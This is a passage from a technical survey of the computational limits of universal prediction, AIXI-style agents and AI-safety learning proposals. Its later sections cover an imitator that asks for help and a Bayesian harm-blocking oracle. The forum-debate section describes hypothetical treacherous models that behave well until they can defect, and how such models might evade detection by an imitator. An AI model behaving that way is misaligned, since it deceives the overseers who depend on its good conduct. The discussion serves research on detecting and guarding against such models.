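The algorithm runs in polynomial time for any fixed accuracy, but it can require an enormous amount of computation. The number of attempts grows exponentially with the block length, and the proof needs longer blocks for better accuracy. Under the proof's bounds, getting within 0.1 of the true probabilities in 90% of cases takes blocks of about 11,000 bits, and therefore more than 2^10,000 attempts for some predictions. This number doesn't grow with the length of the sequence, so the algorithm still counts as efficient in theory. The user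 must also choose a time limit long enough for the source. The theorem covers only predictions of single bits or fixed-length blocks, to a fixed accuracy. The paper leaves longer blocks as an open problem.

### How close NP-hardness comes to cryptography

If Pessiland could be ruled out, the average-case hardness of NP would be enough to make universal prediction infeasible. *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2026) describes how much remains to be proved. It considers the problem of estimating, from random labelled examples, the length of the shortest program that gets nearly all the labels right. The estimate may be off by some factor, and the problem's difficulty depends on how large that factor is.

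The factor is measured against ℓ, the advice complexity of the source of examples. Roughly, ℓ is the number of bits of help a sampling program needs to produce each example, where the help may depend on the program's coin tosses. It can be small even when the source is very complicated. A random function on n bits takes about 2ⁿ bits to describe, but a program can pick the input at random and needs only one bit of help to label it.

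For large enough ℓ, the results are as follows:

| Allowed error factor | The estimate is hard on average if and only if |
|---|---|
| ℓ^(1−o(1)), slightly less than ℓ | Some NP problem is hard on average |
| C × ℓ, for a large enough constant C | One-way functions exist |

The o(1) term shrinks towards zero as ℓ grows. Pessiland exists if and only if the estimate is hard with the first factor but easy with the second, so closing this small gap would rule out Pessiland. That may be difficult, because the hardness proof for the first factor relies on a problem about logical formulas, and the proof's result for that problem is already nearly the best possible under a standard belief about NP.

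The result also separates prediction from finding the simplest explanation. In Pessiland, an efficient algorithm could predict most efficient sources almost as well as the ideal predictor, but it could not reliably estimate the length of the shortest good explanation to within a factor slightly smaller than ℓ.

### Kosoy's conjecture

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has looked for a prior that covers a very wide range of hypotheses but allows efficient inference. She used to think a time-limited Solomonoff prior could not be that prior, because exact Bayesian inference with it is NP-hard and would distinguish pseudorandom sequences from random ones. She now thinks pseudorandomness may be the only obstacle, since time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is easy to compute on average if one-way functions don't exist.

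Kosoy compares the seed of a generator to a password. Neither has any structure, so a learner may have no better method than trying every possibility. A theory of learning can allow for this by letting the bound on the learner's loss grow exponentially with the length of the password. She conjectures that a similar bound is possible for a time-limited Solomonoff prior, and that an efficient algorithm could achieve it.

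Such a guarantee would treat the structured and random parts of a description differently. The generator's code is structured and a fixed seed is random, so the guarantee could include a penalty exponential in the seed's length. For a 128-bit seed, the penalty would be about 10³⁸, too large for the guarantee to give a useful bound on sequences of any practical length. If the seed is instead drawn at random, the source is easy to sample but hard to predict from past output. Kosoy would measure complexity by the difficulty of prediction, so this source would count as very complex and would not contradict the guarantee either.

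No existing theory defines the structured part of a description under a time limit in the way this argument requires. Kosoy also says that her evidence is much weaker because the result about one-way functions holds only on average. The 2025 result of Hirahara and Nanashima covers every efficient source, but it assumes that time-bounded complexity is easy to approximate for every string. No one knows whether the absence of one-way functions would be enough for this. These theorems don't test the conjecture directly, because they describe a world without cryptography, while the conjecture is about what an efficient algorithm can still guarantee in a world with it.

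### Networks that imitate the ideal predictor

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate Solomonoff prediction. They generated random programs, ran them with limits on length and time, and trained the networks to predict each next symbol of the output. The predictor with the lowest average log loss on such data is the Bayesian mixture over the programs. A large enough network would therefore learn the time-limited ideal if training found the best weights, which they call an unrealistic assumption. Most random programs produce dull output, so they also sampled programs in a way that yielded 137 times as many interesting ones. They proved that the ideal predictor remains universal under this kind of change.

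Larger networks performed better, and large transformers trained on the programs' output did well on other prediction tasks. The researchers also trained networks on simpler sources, in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of previous ones. On 6,000 test sequences of 256 symbols, the largest transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time) matched the optimal Bayesian predictor. An efficient exact method already exists for these sources, so the result shows that a network can learn Bayesian prediction when it is computationally easy. The result is not evidence about cases where the ideal predictor would have to search through many programs.

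*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) mentions a newer network that learned to approximate the minimum description length principle, which prefers the model that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects to calling such networks approximations of Solomonoff prediction, because in the experiments of Grau-Moya and colleagues the random programs supply the structure in the data and the network only learns to fit it by ordinary training. This is a fair point about where the preference for short programs comes from, but it is irrelevant to how well the trained network predicts.

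Sterkenburg raises the more basic problem that M depends on the choice of universal computer, and for any computable predictor, we can choose a computer that makes that predictor count as an approximation of the ideal. Also, no computable predictor has the ideal's guarantee of success on all computable sequences. So saying that a network approximates Solomonoff prediction is informative only if we also say how large its errors are and on which sources.

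In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) calculated how much a small training error can matter. If a network's total log loss, averaged over all the programs, is within η bits of the ideal, then its extra squared error, averaged over sources in the same way, is at most a constant times η. On a single source μ, however, the extra error can be on the order of η × 2^K(μ).

A network can have an excellent average score and still fail completely on a rare source. For example, suppose a sequence begins with a string that appears in only one in a million training sequences. A network could predict perfectly through the end of that string and then treat the next 10,000 symbols as coin tosses. This would add at most 0.01 bits to its average loss, but its total squared error on that sequence would be 5,000, whereas the ideal predictor's total squared error on a source with a 20-bit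 program is at most about 14.

More training data from a rare but important family of sources can reduce this problem. Li and Teng proved that if no source is more than C times as common in use as in training, the average squared error exceeds the ideal predictor's by at most on the order of log C + Cη. Extra data gives an important source more weight in training, which reduces C. More data would not help a network predict a secure generator with fresh seeds, because the limit there is computing time, and no efficient predictor can do better than guess.

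## What do the results imply for models of ideal agents?

An agent has to choose actions as well as predict what comes next. In 2000, Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff prediction to agents with AIXI, which became the best-known formal model of an ideal agent. No algorithm can compute AIXI's choices exactly, and if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can approximate them in every environment that is easy to simulate. Unlike a predictor, an agent can run experiments, which make some environments much easier to learn, but it can't restart the world after each one, and some of its mistakes may be permanent.

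### How AIXI chooses

AIXI receives an observation and a numerical reward after each action. It considers every program that would have produced its observations and rewards so far in response to its past actions. As in Solomonoff prediction, it gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). For every possible plan, it calculates the weighted average of the total reward up to some final step. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest average and repeats the calculation at the next step.

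Suppose only two programs still fit the history. In the first, which is 10 bits long, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. In the second, which is 12 bits long, the left lever gives 1 and the right lever gives 3. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the probabilities are 80% and 20%. With one step left, AIXI pulls the left lever, because the right one gives only 0.6 on average.

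With ten steps left, AIXI tries the right lever first. If that lever gives no reward, AIXI goes back to the left lever and ends with a total reward of 9. If it gives 3, AIXI keeps pulling it and ends with 30. The expected total is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 30 = 13.2, compared with 10 for always pulling the left lever. AIXI therefore needs no separate rule for when to explore.

Hutter also described a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of up to l bits that run for up to t steps. It needs on the order of t × 2^l steps to choose each action, which is more than 10³⁰ for l = 100.

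### Experiments without a reset

An experiment is like a membership query, since the agent tries a sequence of actions and sees the result. L* can learn any finite automaton from such queries and a teacher's counterexamples, but it has to reset the automaton before each query, which a robot exploring a building can't do. *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences* (Rivest and Schapire, 1989; full version 1993) showed how to learn without a reset.

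A homing sequence is a fixed sequence of actions whose outputs reveal which state the machine ends in. Every minimal finite automaton has one, according to *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013). For example, 11 is a homing sequence for the automaton that accepts a string if the number of 1s is divisible by 3, if the automaton outputs 1 after each symbol that leaves it in its accepting state and 0 after any other.

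| State before | Outputs during 11 | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder 0 | 0, 0 | Remainder 2 |
| Remainder 1 | 0, 1 | Remainder 0 |
| Remainder 2 | 1, 0 | Remainder 1 |

The learner runs a separate copy of L* for each possible output of the homing sequence. Whenever it performs 11 and sees 0, 1, it always ends up in the same state, so the copy of L* for that output can treat this state as its start and make its next query. The learner then performs 11 again and continues with the copy that matches the new output.

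A learner that doesn't know a homing sequence can build one. Suppose it starts with the single input 1. After seeing the output 0, it inputs another 1, which sometimes produces a 0 and sometimes a 1. One state can't give two different outputs for the same input, so the machine must have been in different states after the first 0, and the learner adds the second 1 to its sequence. Each extension separates states that used to give the same outputs, so a machine with n states needs at most n − 1 extensions.

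Rivest and Schapire's algorithm takes time polynomial in the size of the automaton, the length of the longest counterexample and log(1/δ), where δ is the chance of failure. But it needs a teacher to supply the counterexamples. An agent without a teacher gets a counterexample only when one of its predictions fails, which may never happen. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* (Ron and Rubinfeld, 1997) illustrates this with combination locks, which are much like the automaton that accepts one secret string. A lock outputs only 0s until the learner performs the right combination, so a learner that always predicts 0 gets no counterexamples until the lock opens.

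Ron and Rubinfeld proved that a learner needs neither the reset nor the teacher if the automaton has a small cover time. The cover time is the number of steps a random walk from any state needs to have at least an even chance of visiting every state. The learner must know an upper bound on the cover time in advance, because it can't efficiently tell a lock from a machine that always outputs 0.

### Passwords and irreversible mistakes

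Learning theorists often judge an agent by its regret, the difference between the reward it earns and the reward that the best policy for its environment would have earned. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy considers what kind of regret bound might hold for all environments without irreversible moves. One natural candidate is

K^α × τ^β × T^γ.

Here K is the length of the environment's description in bits, τ is the number of steps it takes to get from any state to any other, and T is the total number of steps. The exponents are constants. Because γ is below 1, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as T grows.

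Kosoy's password environment rules out any such bound. An agent types bits at a terminal, which compares each block of 100 bits with a secret password. If they match, the agent enters a state where it gets a reward of 1 per step. Otherwise, it starts again. It gets no reward anywhere else.

The environment takes about 100 bits to describe, plus a fixed amount for the rules. Someone who knows the password can get from any state to any other in at most 199 steps. But an agent that doesn't know it can make 10¹⁸ attempts in 10²⁰ steps, and its chance of success is below one in 10¹². Its regret is therefore about 10²⁰. With α = β = 1 and γ = 1/2, the bound would be 100 × 199 × 10¹⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁴. For any other choice of exponents, the regret also exceeds the bound if the password is long enough.

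Computing power doesn't help here. AIXI would have to guess too, because its observations contain no information about the password except which guesses have failed. This is why Kosoy's conjecture includes an exponential allowance for passwords.

In the password environment, the agent can at least try again. In another of Kosoy's examples, action A leads permanently to a reward of −1 and action B to a reward of +1, while in a second environment the effects are swapped. An agent that always starts with the same action gets 2 less per step than the best action would give, forever, in one of these environments. An agent that tosses a coin gets 1 less per step on average in both. AIXI would choose the action that is better in whichever environment has more weight in its prior. That choice is the best on average over the prior, but it doesn't guarantee a good result in the environment AIXI is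 actually in.

People avoid many such traps because they have safer evidence. Someone who has never fallen off a cliff can infer what would happen from watching a stone fall. A learning theory that allowed for traps would have to assume a similar connection between harmless observations and dangerous actions.

Traps also make planning much harder than prediction. A Bayesian predictor with ten deterministic hypotheses only has to drop each hypothesis that makes a wrong prediction. Kosoy notes that for an agent that faces irreversible moves, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard with a small number of deterministic hypotheses.

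### When prediction is easier than exploration

An agent can have trouble exploring even with a good way of making predictions. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) proved this for environments with a small number of hidden states. The agent sees only a complicated observation, such as a camera image, which determines the state in a way the agent doesn't know. In the prediction task, a learner receives observations with labels that depend on the hidden state, and must predict the labels of new observations. In the exploration task, an agent receives no labels and must find policies that reach each state about as reliably as possible.

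Their simplest example has two hidden states, 0 and 1, and each episode has two steps. The first state is random, and the agent's action either keeps it or switches it. Each observation has three parts:

- a random string of bits
- the parity of the bits at a secret set of positions, flipped if the state is 1, and then flipped again with probability 49%
- an encrypted copy of the state, which the secret set can decrypt.

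To find the secret set, a learner has to cancel the state's effect on the parity bit, and in the prediction task it can use the labels to do this. If a label matches the state 90% of the time, adding it to the parity bit gives an ordinary noisy parity example that is right 50.8% of the time.

An exploring agent has no labels, so it can only compare the two observations in an episode. It knows whether its action switched the state, so it can add the two parity bits to cancel the state. But this combines the noise in both bits, and the result is right only 50.02% of the time.

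Golowich and colleagues assume that the time needed to solve noisy parity grows faster than any polynomial in the inverse of the advantage over 50%, as that advantage shrinks. In this example, the gap appears only if the agent must reach a chosen state almost every time, since random actions already reach either state half the time. The full construction uses longer episodes, in which random actions work badly, and can make exploration slower than prediction by a factor of any chosen power of the environment's size. This gap is polynomial, so it doesn't show that exploration takes exponential time when prediction is efficient.

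A second theorem shows that an agent with access to a ready-made predictor may still need exponential time to earn good rewards, unless the predictor is exponentially accurate. The theorem assumes that strong enough pseudorandom permutations exist (pseudorandom functions that are also reversible). In the environments the proof uses, every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same mix of hidden states, so the agent has no efficient way to produce informative labels for the predictor to learn from.

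Efficient prediction is enough for efficient reinforcement learning if the agent already has data from the whole environment, if each episode has only one action, or if actions have no random effects. These simpler cases suggest that the gap between prediction and reinforcement learning comes from having to explore a hidden, random environment over several steps.

### The dilemma of priors

A theory of ideal agents that takes computation into account needs a prior, and each of the obvious choices has a serious problem. Suppose first that the prior covers every environment that an efficient program can simulate. One such environment is a terminal that picks a random string x, displays f(x) for some one-way function f, and rewards the agent for entering any string that f maps to the same value. Once AIXI had learned the rules, it could compute such a string and enter it on the first attempt.

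An efficient agent can't reliably find a string that the one-way function f maps to the value shown on the terminal. If it could, we could invert f by acting as the terminal, showing the agent the value we wanted to invert, and waiting for it to enter a string that worked. We wouldn't need to know such a string beforehand, because we could check each entry by computing f. A short program can run the terminal, so any prior over all efficient environments must give it some fixed weight. If one-way functions exist, every efficient agent therefore falls short of the best possible average reward by at least a fixed amount.

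The alternative is a prior for which good decisions are feasible. Kosoy's examples are environments with few states, where the agent sees which state it is in, and some extensions of these. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes three shortcomings of the known priors of this kind: they rule out traps, usually don't favour simpler hypotheses, and are too limited to describe the real world. Even a world with 20 objects, each with 10 possible states, has 10²⁰ states in total.

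With a tractable prior, the true environment probably isn't among the agent's hypotheses, so the problem is no longer realizable. Bayesian updating can then lead to unwarranted confidence. Suppose an agent watches a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that heads has probability 1/4 or that it has probability 3/4. Each toss shifts the odds by a factor of 3, toward 3/4 if it lands heads and toward 1/4 if it lands tails. After 10,000 tosses, a surplus of 100 heads or tails is quite normal, and it gives odds of 3¹⁰⁰ to 1, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷ to 1. The agent is then almost certain of one hypothesis, although both are equally far from the truth, and later tosses may make it just as certain of the other.

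Other agents make the problem worse. If Alice's hypotheses include an exact simulation of Bob, and Bob's include an exact simulation of Alice, neither simulation ever finishes. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein avoided this by giving both agents access to the same idealised device, called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about what programs will do. Kosoy points out that this only works if someone has arranged for all the agents to use the same oracle.

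There is a well-developed theory of how to predict nearly as well as the best available hypothesis when no available hypothesis is true. Kosoy reports that much less is known about the corresponding problem for agents that act.

### Keeping the ideal as a standard

One response is to keep AIXI and Solomonoff prediction as standards that real systems can approach but never reach. Solomonoff called his theory a "gold standard" for this reason. Many useful theories describe something nobody can build, and AIXI may still be a good toy model of how a preference for simple hypotheses affects an agent's choices.

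Sterkenburg discusses a 2023 objection by the philosopher Sven Neth. Defenders of Solomonoff prediction excuse the arbitrary choice of universal computer on the grounds that, with enough data, predictors based on different computers almost always come to agree. When critics object that Solomonoff prediction is uncomputable, defenders reply that it has computable approximations. Neth argues that these two replies don't work together, because the approximations need not come to agree.

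Suppose two approximations observe the binary digits of π. One has enough time to run a program that computes them, while the other can only treat them as coin tosses. The first soon predicts every digit with near certainty, but the second stays at 50% accuracy forever. The first is clearly better here. But every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, so two approximations may each miss a pattern that the other finds, and more data won't settle which to use.

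Sterkenburg goes further and concludes that the advice to approximate the ideal has almost no content. The advice amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, which doesn't help anyone decide which ones to leave out. Every computable learner has to leave some out, so Sterkenburg thinks researchers should concentrate on which assumptions suit the data they expect.

The cryptographic results also imply that imitating the ideal agent can be a mistake. Suppose the terminal charges 1 for each attempt and pays 1,000 for a correct string. AIXI should pay for an attempt, since it can calculate the answer. But if the string has 100 random bits, an efficient agent should decline because its chance of success is negligible.

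Scott Aaronson's 2011 essay "Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity" argues more generally that epistemology should include computational limits. At the time, the largest known prime number was 2^43112609 − 1. The next prime after it is just as well defined, but nobody would say they knew it. Aaronson suggests that knowing a number means having an efficient algorithm that demonstrably produces its digits. An ideal Bayesian, by contrast, knows everything that follows from its evidence, so it would know the factors of an RSA key as soon as it saw the key.

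Polynomial time is a crude test of what someone knows, because an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps passes it but is useless. It also describes how running time grows with input size, so it doesn't strictly apply to a single number. These are reasons to use a finer measure of computation rather than ignore it.

### Bounded optimality

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a different standard in "Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" (1995). They fix a particular machine and a class of environments, and define the bounded-optimal agent as the program that earns the highest expected reward on that machine. A program that spends too long on a calculation and misses its chance to act scores badly. At the terminal that charges for attempts, the bounded-optimal program does not make an attempt.

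Because a small change to the machine could change which program is best, they also defined a looser version. A program is asymptotically bounded optimal if there is some constant k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, the program running on a machine k times faster does at least as well as the best program on the original machine. Their main example was an automated mail sorter that must read each address before the next letter arrives.

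On a machine with limited memory, a bounded-optimal program always exists because there are only finitely many programs, but finding it may be infeasible. Suppose an agent has to decrypt messages encrypted with one fixed RSA key. The bounded-optimal program contains the factors of that key, just as Kearns and Valiant's automata contain Alice's secret. This program is short and fast, but nobody can write it. If the agent instead faces a new random key each time, the best feasible program contains no such secret and treats the messages as unreadable.

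Bounded optimality gives sensible answers only when the designer has chosen a suitable range of environments, and choosing one is much like choosing a prior. It also limits the agent's computation but not the designer's, so part of the original problem remains.

### Uncertainty about calculations

Two other theories describe what a limited reasoner should believe about facts it could work out in principle but has no time to calculate. "Logical Induction" (Garrabrant et al., 2016) presents the first, with an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it finds more proofs. We can think of each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices satisfy the paper's criterion if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

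This criterion leads to reasonable beliefs about calculations that are too long to carry out. Suppose no efficient method predicts certain very distant decimal digits of π better than chance, and each statement is that a particular one of these digits is 7. If the algorithm kept pricing the tickets at 20%, a trader could sell them and profit, because only about 10% would pay. The prices must therefore approach 10%.

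Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can satisfy the logical induction criterion, whereas no algorithm can compute Solomonoff's ideal. But their algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantee applies only in the limit, with no useful bound on how long its probabilities may stay wrong. The theory also covers beliefs, not actions. An agent that relied on it could make an irreversible mistake before its beliefs improved.

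Kosoy and Alexander Appel's "Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators" (2016) compares efficient algorithms with each other instead of with an ideal. An estimator for some quantity is optimal if no other polynomial-time estimator has a noticeably smaller average squared error on inputs from a given source. For example, Eve might estimate the probability that Bob's RSA message is odd. The encrypted number determines the answer, so an ideal Bayesian would give a probability of 0 or 1. But if RSA is secure, no efficient method does noticeably better than chance, so the optimal estimate is always 1/2.

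Optimal estimators obey approximate versions of many laws of probability, so they show how a limited reasoner's beliefs can be coherent. Some of Kosoy and Appel's existence proofs allow the estimator a short string of advice, and there may be no known way to compute that advice. In those cases, as with bounded optimality, the proof shows that a best efficient method exists without showing how to find it.

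### A tractable language for the world

Kosoy is trying to escape the dilemma by finding a prior that is broad but tractable. An agent's prior must make both prediction and planning efficient. Kosoy thinks this requires a new language for building large models out of small parts, because ordinary programs are unsuitable, even with a time limit.

One candidate, which Kosoy calls compositional polytope-MDPs, combines models in two ways. The first joins parts that don't affect each other, and the second stacks processes that run on different time scales. An agent can compute the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the description, even though the number of states may be exponential. This result covers planning by an agent that already has the description, but not the separate problem of learning the description from experience.

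There is some evidence that structure of this kind can help with learning. In *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata*, Rivest and Schapire define an automaton's diversity as the number of essentially different tests an agent can perform on it. One example is a ring of 20 switches, where the agent sees one switch at a time and can flip it or turn the ring. The switches have 2²⁰ arrangements, more than a million, but the result of any test depends only on one switch and whether the agent has flipped it, so there are only 40 different tests. When every action is reversible, as here, their algorithm takes time polynomial in the diversity, regardless of the number of states.

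A world built from simple parts isn't always learnable. Angluin and Kharitonov's intersections of automata are made of small machines, yet they are hard to learn even with membership queries. So any language Kosoy finds must exclude some combinations of simple parts, or at least come without a guarantee that they can be learned efficiently.

The same objection applies to Poggio's broader claim in *A Perspective* (2026) that every efficiently computable function can be built from simple functions of a few inputs each, and that this explains why deep learning works so well. Pseudorandom functions are also efficiently computable, so they have this structure too, yet they are hard to learn. The structure therefore can't be sufficient for efficient learning, though it may be necessary.

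Kosoy also works on agents whose hypotheses don't include the true environment. In an approach called infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. For example, it might be only that a certain door is always unlocked. Formally, the hypothesis allows a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case within that set. Two later papers that Kosoy lists extend this kind of idea. One gives regret bounds for such hypotheses, and the other studies a form of prediction in which the learner may name several possible labels.

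A partial hypothesis can be true even if the world is too complicated to simulate, so infra-Bayesianism is a promising response to the second half of the dilemma. However, it protects the agent only against the worst case that its hypothesis allows. If the hypothesis leaves out something important, the agent may be much too cautious. The agent still has to find good hypotheses efficiently, and the hardness results apply to that search too.

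Kosoy suggests that deep learning may already use a prior of the right kind, which a theory of deep learning could reveal. There is some evidence that neural networks are biased toward simple functions. Sterkenburg describes a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues, who chose a network's weights at random and looked at which Boolean functions resulted. Functions that a standard compression method could describe briefly were exponentially more common. Sterkenburg accepts that this is interesting, but objects to treating one compression method as a stand-in for simplicity in general. We would still need to know which kinds of data suit this bias.

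Gradient descent fails to learn long parities, a simple class of rules, without intermediate steps, even though another efficient algorithm can learn them. This also suggests that if deep learning does embody a tractable prior, that prior is not the broadest one possible.

A trained network could also speed up Levin search, an older method that runs all programs at once and gives each a share of the computing time equal to its weight. If a program with weight w solves a problem in t steps, and the search can recognise a correct solution, it takes about t/w steps in total. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) considers guarantees of this kind with a language model in place of a universal computer. Weighting by length would multiply the running time of a 100-bit program by 2¹⁰⁰. If the model gives that program a probability of 1/1,000, the factor is 1,000. The improvement depends on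 what the model has learned about similar problems. For a random 100-bit password there is nothing to learn, so the search still takes about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts.

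## Can an AI learn human behaviour and values efficiently?

Several proposals for safe AI assume that a system can learn how people would act, what would harm them or what they want. Each proposal gives the learner different information and a different hypothesis class, so different hardness results apply.

| What the system must learn | Information it gets | Hypothesis class | Computational obstacle |
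|---|---|---|---|
| How a person would act | The person's actions, some of them on request | A countable set of programs | Some fast programs compute pseudorandom functions |
| Whether an action would cause harm | Observations of the world | A countable set of theories | Finding the plausible theories |
| What a person wants | Choices and answers to questions | Goals, combined with ways of pursuing them | A person's goals could be as complex as a small circuit |

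### An imitator that asks when unsure

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed a system that copies a human demonstrator and asks for help when it is unsure. It learns while it acts, in an environment that never resets.

The imitator starts with a countable set of policies, each with a prior weight. A policy gives the probability of each action after any history of events. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then ranks the policies and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it, where α is a small number the designer chooses.

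The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept policy assigns to that action, and asks the demonstrator with the probability left over. Suppose it has kept two policies, one that assigns 70% to going left and 30% to going right, and another that assigns 60% to left and 40% to right. The imitator goes left with probability 60%, goes right with probability 30%, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining 10%.

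If the true policy is among those kept, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the demonstrator would be. The demonstrator may also choose that action when asked, so with a 10% chance of asking, the action's total probability is at most 1.1 times its probability under the demonstrator alone. These factors multiply over many steps, so a guarantee about rare disasters also requires a limit on the number of questions.

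Let w be the prior weight of the true policy and A the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy is always among those kept with probability at least 1 − α/w. If we cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the results over an unlimited number of steps, the expected total is at most

A × (24/w + 12) / α³.

The probability of asking therefore shrinks to zero. But with two actions, w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, the bound is about 4.8 × 10¹⁹. If α is a fixed fraction of w, the bound grows like 1/w⁴.

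In a small test, the imitator did far better than the theorem guarantees. It copied a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients, and there were 531,441 possible policies. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it averaged about 487 questions per run, and no client quit. If all the policies start with equal weight, the theorem only limits the sum of cubes to about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

The main theorem is that a disaster that is unlikely enough under the demonstrator is also unlikely under the imitator. This bound is also weak. In the two-action example, over 1,000 steps, it is below 100% only if the disaster's probability under the demonstrator is less than about 10^(−158,000,000). The theorem also requires the true policy to be in the imitator's set, and α to be smaller than a prior weight that the designer has to guess.

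### Few questions, unlimited computation

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the set of policies could be all programs that run in linear time, with more weight on shorter ones. The time limit makes the imitator computable. However, about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits could be programs, and none of the theorems bounds the computation needed to compare them.

Cryptography shows that no efficient imitator can learn every demonstrator's behaviour. Suppose the demonstrator sees a random string at each step and answers yes or no using a pseudorandom function with a secret 128-bit key. An ideal imitator that knew the function's code could soon work out the key. An efficient imitator can't predict new answers, so it must either keep asking the demonstrator almost every time or get about half of its own answers wrong.

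An imitator that keeps asking the demonstrator what to do is safe, but it saves the demonstrator no work. The imitator becomes dangerous if the designer saves time by having it consider only some of the possible policies and leaves out the demonstrator's true policy.

Questions also help this imitator less than they help L*, because it can only ask what the demonstrator would do in the current situation and can't make up situations to ask about. If the situations it encounters are Kearns and Valiant's strings and the demonstrator follows a small finite automaton, an efficient imitator that rarely asked questions and rarely made mistakes would break RSA.

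A forum post about the paper, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, led to a long debate about questions and computation. The inner alignment problem is the danger that training selects a model with goals of its own, which behaves well until it has a good opportunity to pursue them. The imitator guards against such treacherous models by asking whenever a plausible model disagrees with the others.

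One commenter objected that each treacherous model could defect at a different moment. Each question might then eliminate only one model, so the number of questions would grow like 1/w instead of log(1/w). The commenter also thought w was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴).

Another participant sketched a better method for a demonstrator who has two possible actions and never acts randomly. If treacherous models have total prior weight ε and the true model has weight at least δ, this method needs roughly log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ questions. For ε = 2⁻²⁰ and δ = 2⁻³⁰, that is about 1,044 questions. But if treacherous models can be 100 bits shorter than the true one, ε/δ could be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

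The post's author expected the ratio to be much smaller, because a treacherous model has to work out what the demonstrator would do and also plan its treachery, and the first part alone should make a simpler, honest model. The first commenter replied that a part of a program can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. The debate didn't settle how large the ratio is.

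The computational objection was that gradient descent searches for one good model instead of tracking many. Defenders of the approach suggested training several networks from different random starting points and asking for help when they disagree. But networks trained in similar ways may make the same errors, so they wouldn't disagree when it matters. The author accepted this and claimed a solution only "in theory", for idealised Bayesian reasoning. The theorem shows that an imitator could learn safely from the available evidence, but not that anyone could build one that runs in a reasonable time.

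### Demonstrators outside the class

A practical set of policies is unlikely to contain an exact model of a person. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how much this limits an imitator that learns from recorded behaviour. In the paper's main example, the probability of each next action, or next word, depends on a weighted sum of known features. If the demonstrator fits this description, gradient ascent learns the weights efficiently, and the error doesn't grow with the length of the sequence.

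If no model in the class matches the demonstrator exactly, small errors can accumulate. Rohatgi and colleagues measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions over whole sequences, which is 0 if they are identical. Suppose sequences have 1,000 steps and the best model in the class is at a squared distance of 0.0001 from the demonstrator. On any measure of quality from 0 to 1, that model's average score is at most 0.01 below the demonstrator's. Standard next-word prediction can produce a model whose squared distance is about 1,000 times as large, at 0.1, and whose average score is up to 0.32 below the demonstrator's. These figures ignore constant factors. Any method that adds up a separate loss for each step has this problem in the worst case.

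The data contains enough information to do much better. A slow statistical method always gets within a constant factor of the best model's squared distance, however long the sequences are. But if noisy parity is hard even for algorithms that take somewhat less than exponential time, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a constant factor. The proof spreads a noisy parity problem over many steps, so that each step alone looks almost random. The result applies to improper learners too. It also rules out factors that grow with the sequence length, as long as they grow more slowly than every power of that length by a certain margin.

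An efficient algorithm might still achieve a factor like the square root of the sequence length. When there are two possible actions, Rohatgi and colleagues can divide the factor by any constant K in polynomial time by learning the sequence in blocks of K steps.

The hardness result doesn't apply if the learner also sees the demonstrator's exact probabilities. That is possible when one AI system imitates another, but people can't report theirs. It is also an open question whether a learner could avoid the problem by asking the demonstrator questions during training, so the result doesn't directly rule out an efficient version of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator.

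### Predicting harm from a Bayesian posterior

A system could predict whether each proposed action would cause harm and block the dangerous ones, instead of copying a safe person. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a learner with a countable set of theories about the world, one of which is true. The learner multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm that the theory predicts, and uses the theory with the largest product.

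| Posterior probability of the theory | Harm it predicts | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 9% | 50% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 100% | 1% |

In this example, the learner treats the risk as 50%, although the average over all three theories is 6.4%. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough independent observations from a fixed source, the true risk is no higher than this cautious estimate. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed. A second theorem covers observations that aren't independent. In that case, the learner keeps a set of plausible theories, using the same rule as the imitator, and uses the highest risk any of them predicts.

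The paper tested these rules in a game with ten actions and 1,024 possible theories, few enough to compute the posterior exactly, so the test did not measure errors from approximating it. With the strictest settings, the second rule blocked almost every action, and with loose ones it often underestimated the risk of dangerous actions. The paper lists three open problems: estimating the posterior efficiently, searching for a cautious theory, and correcting a trained predictor's errors.

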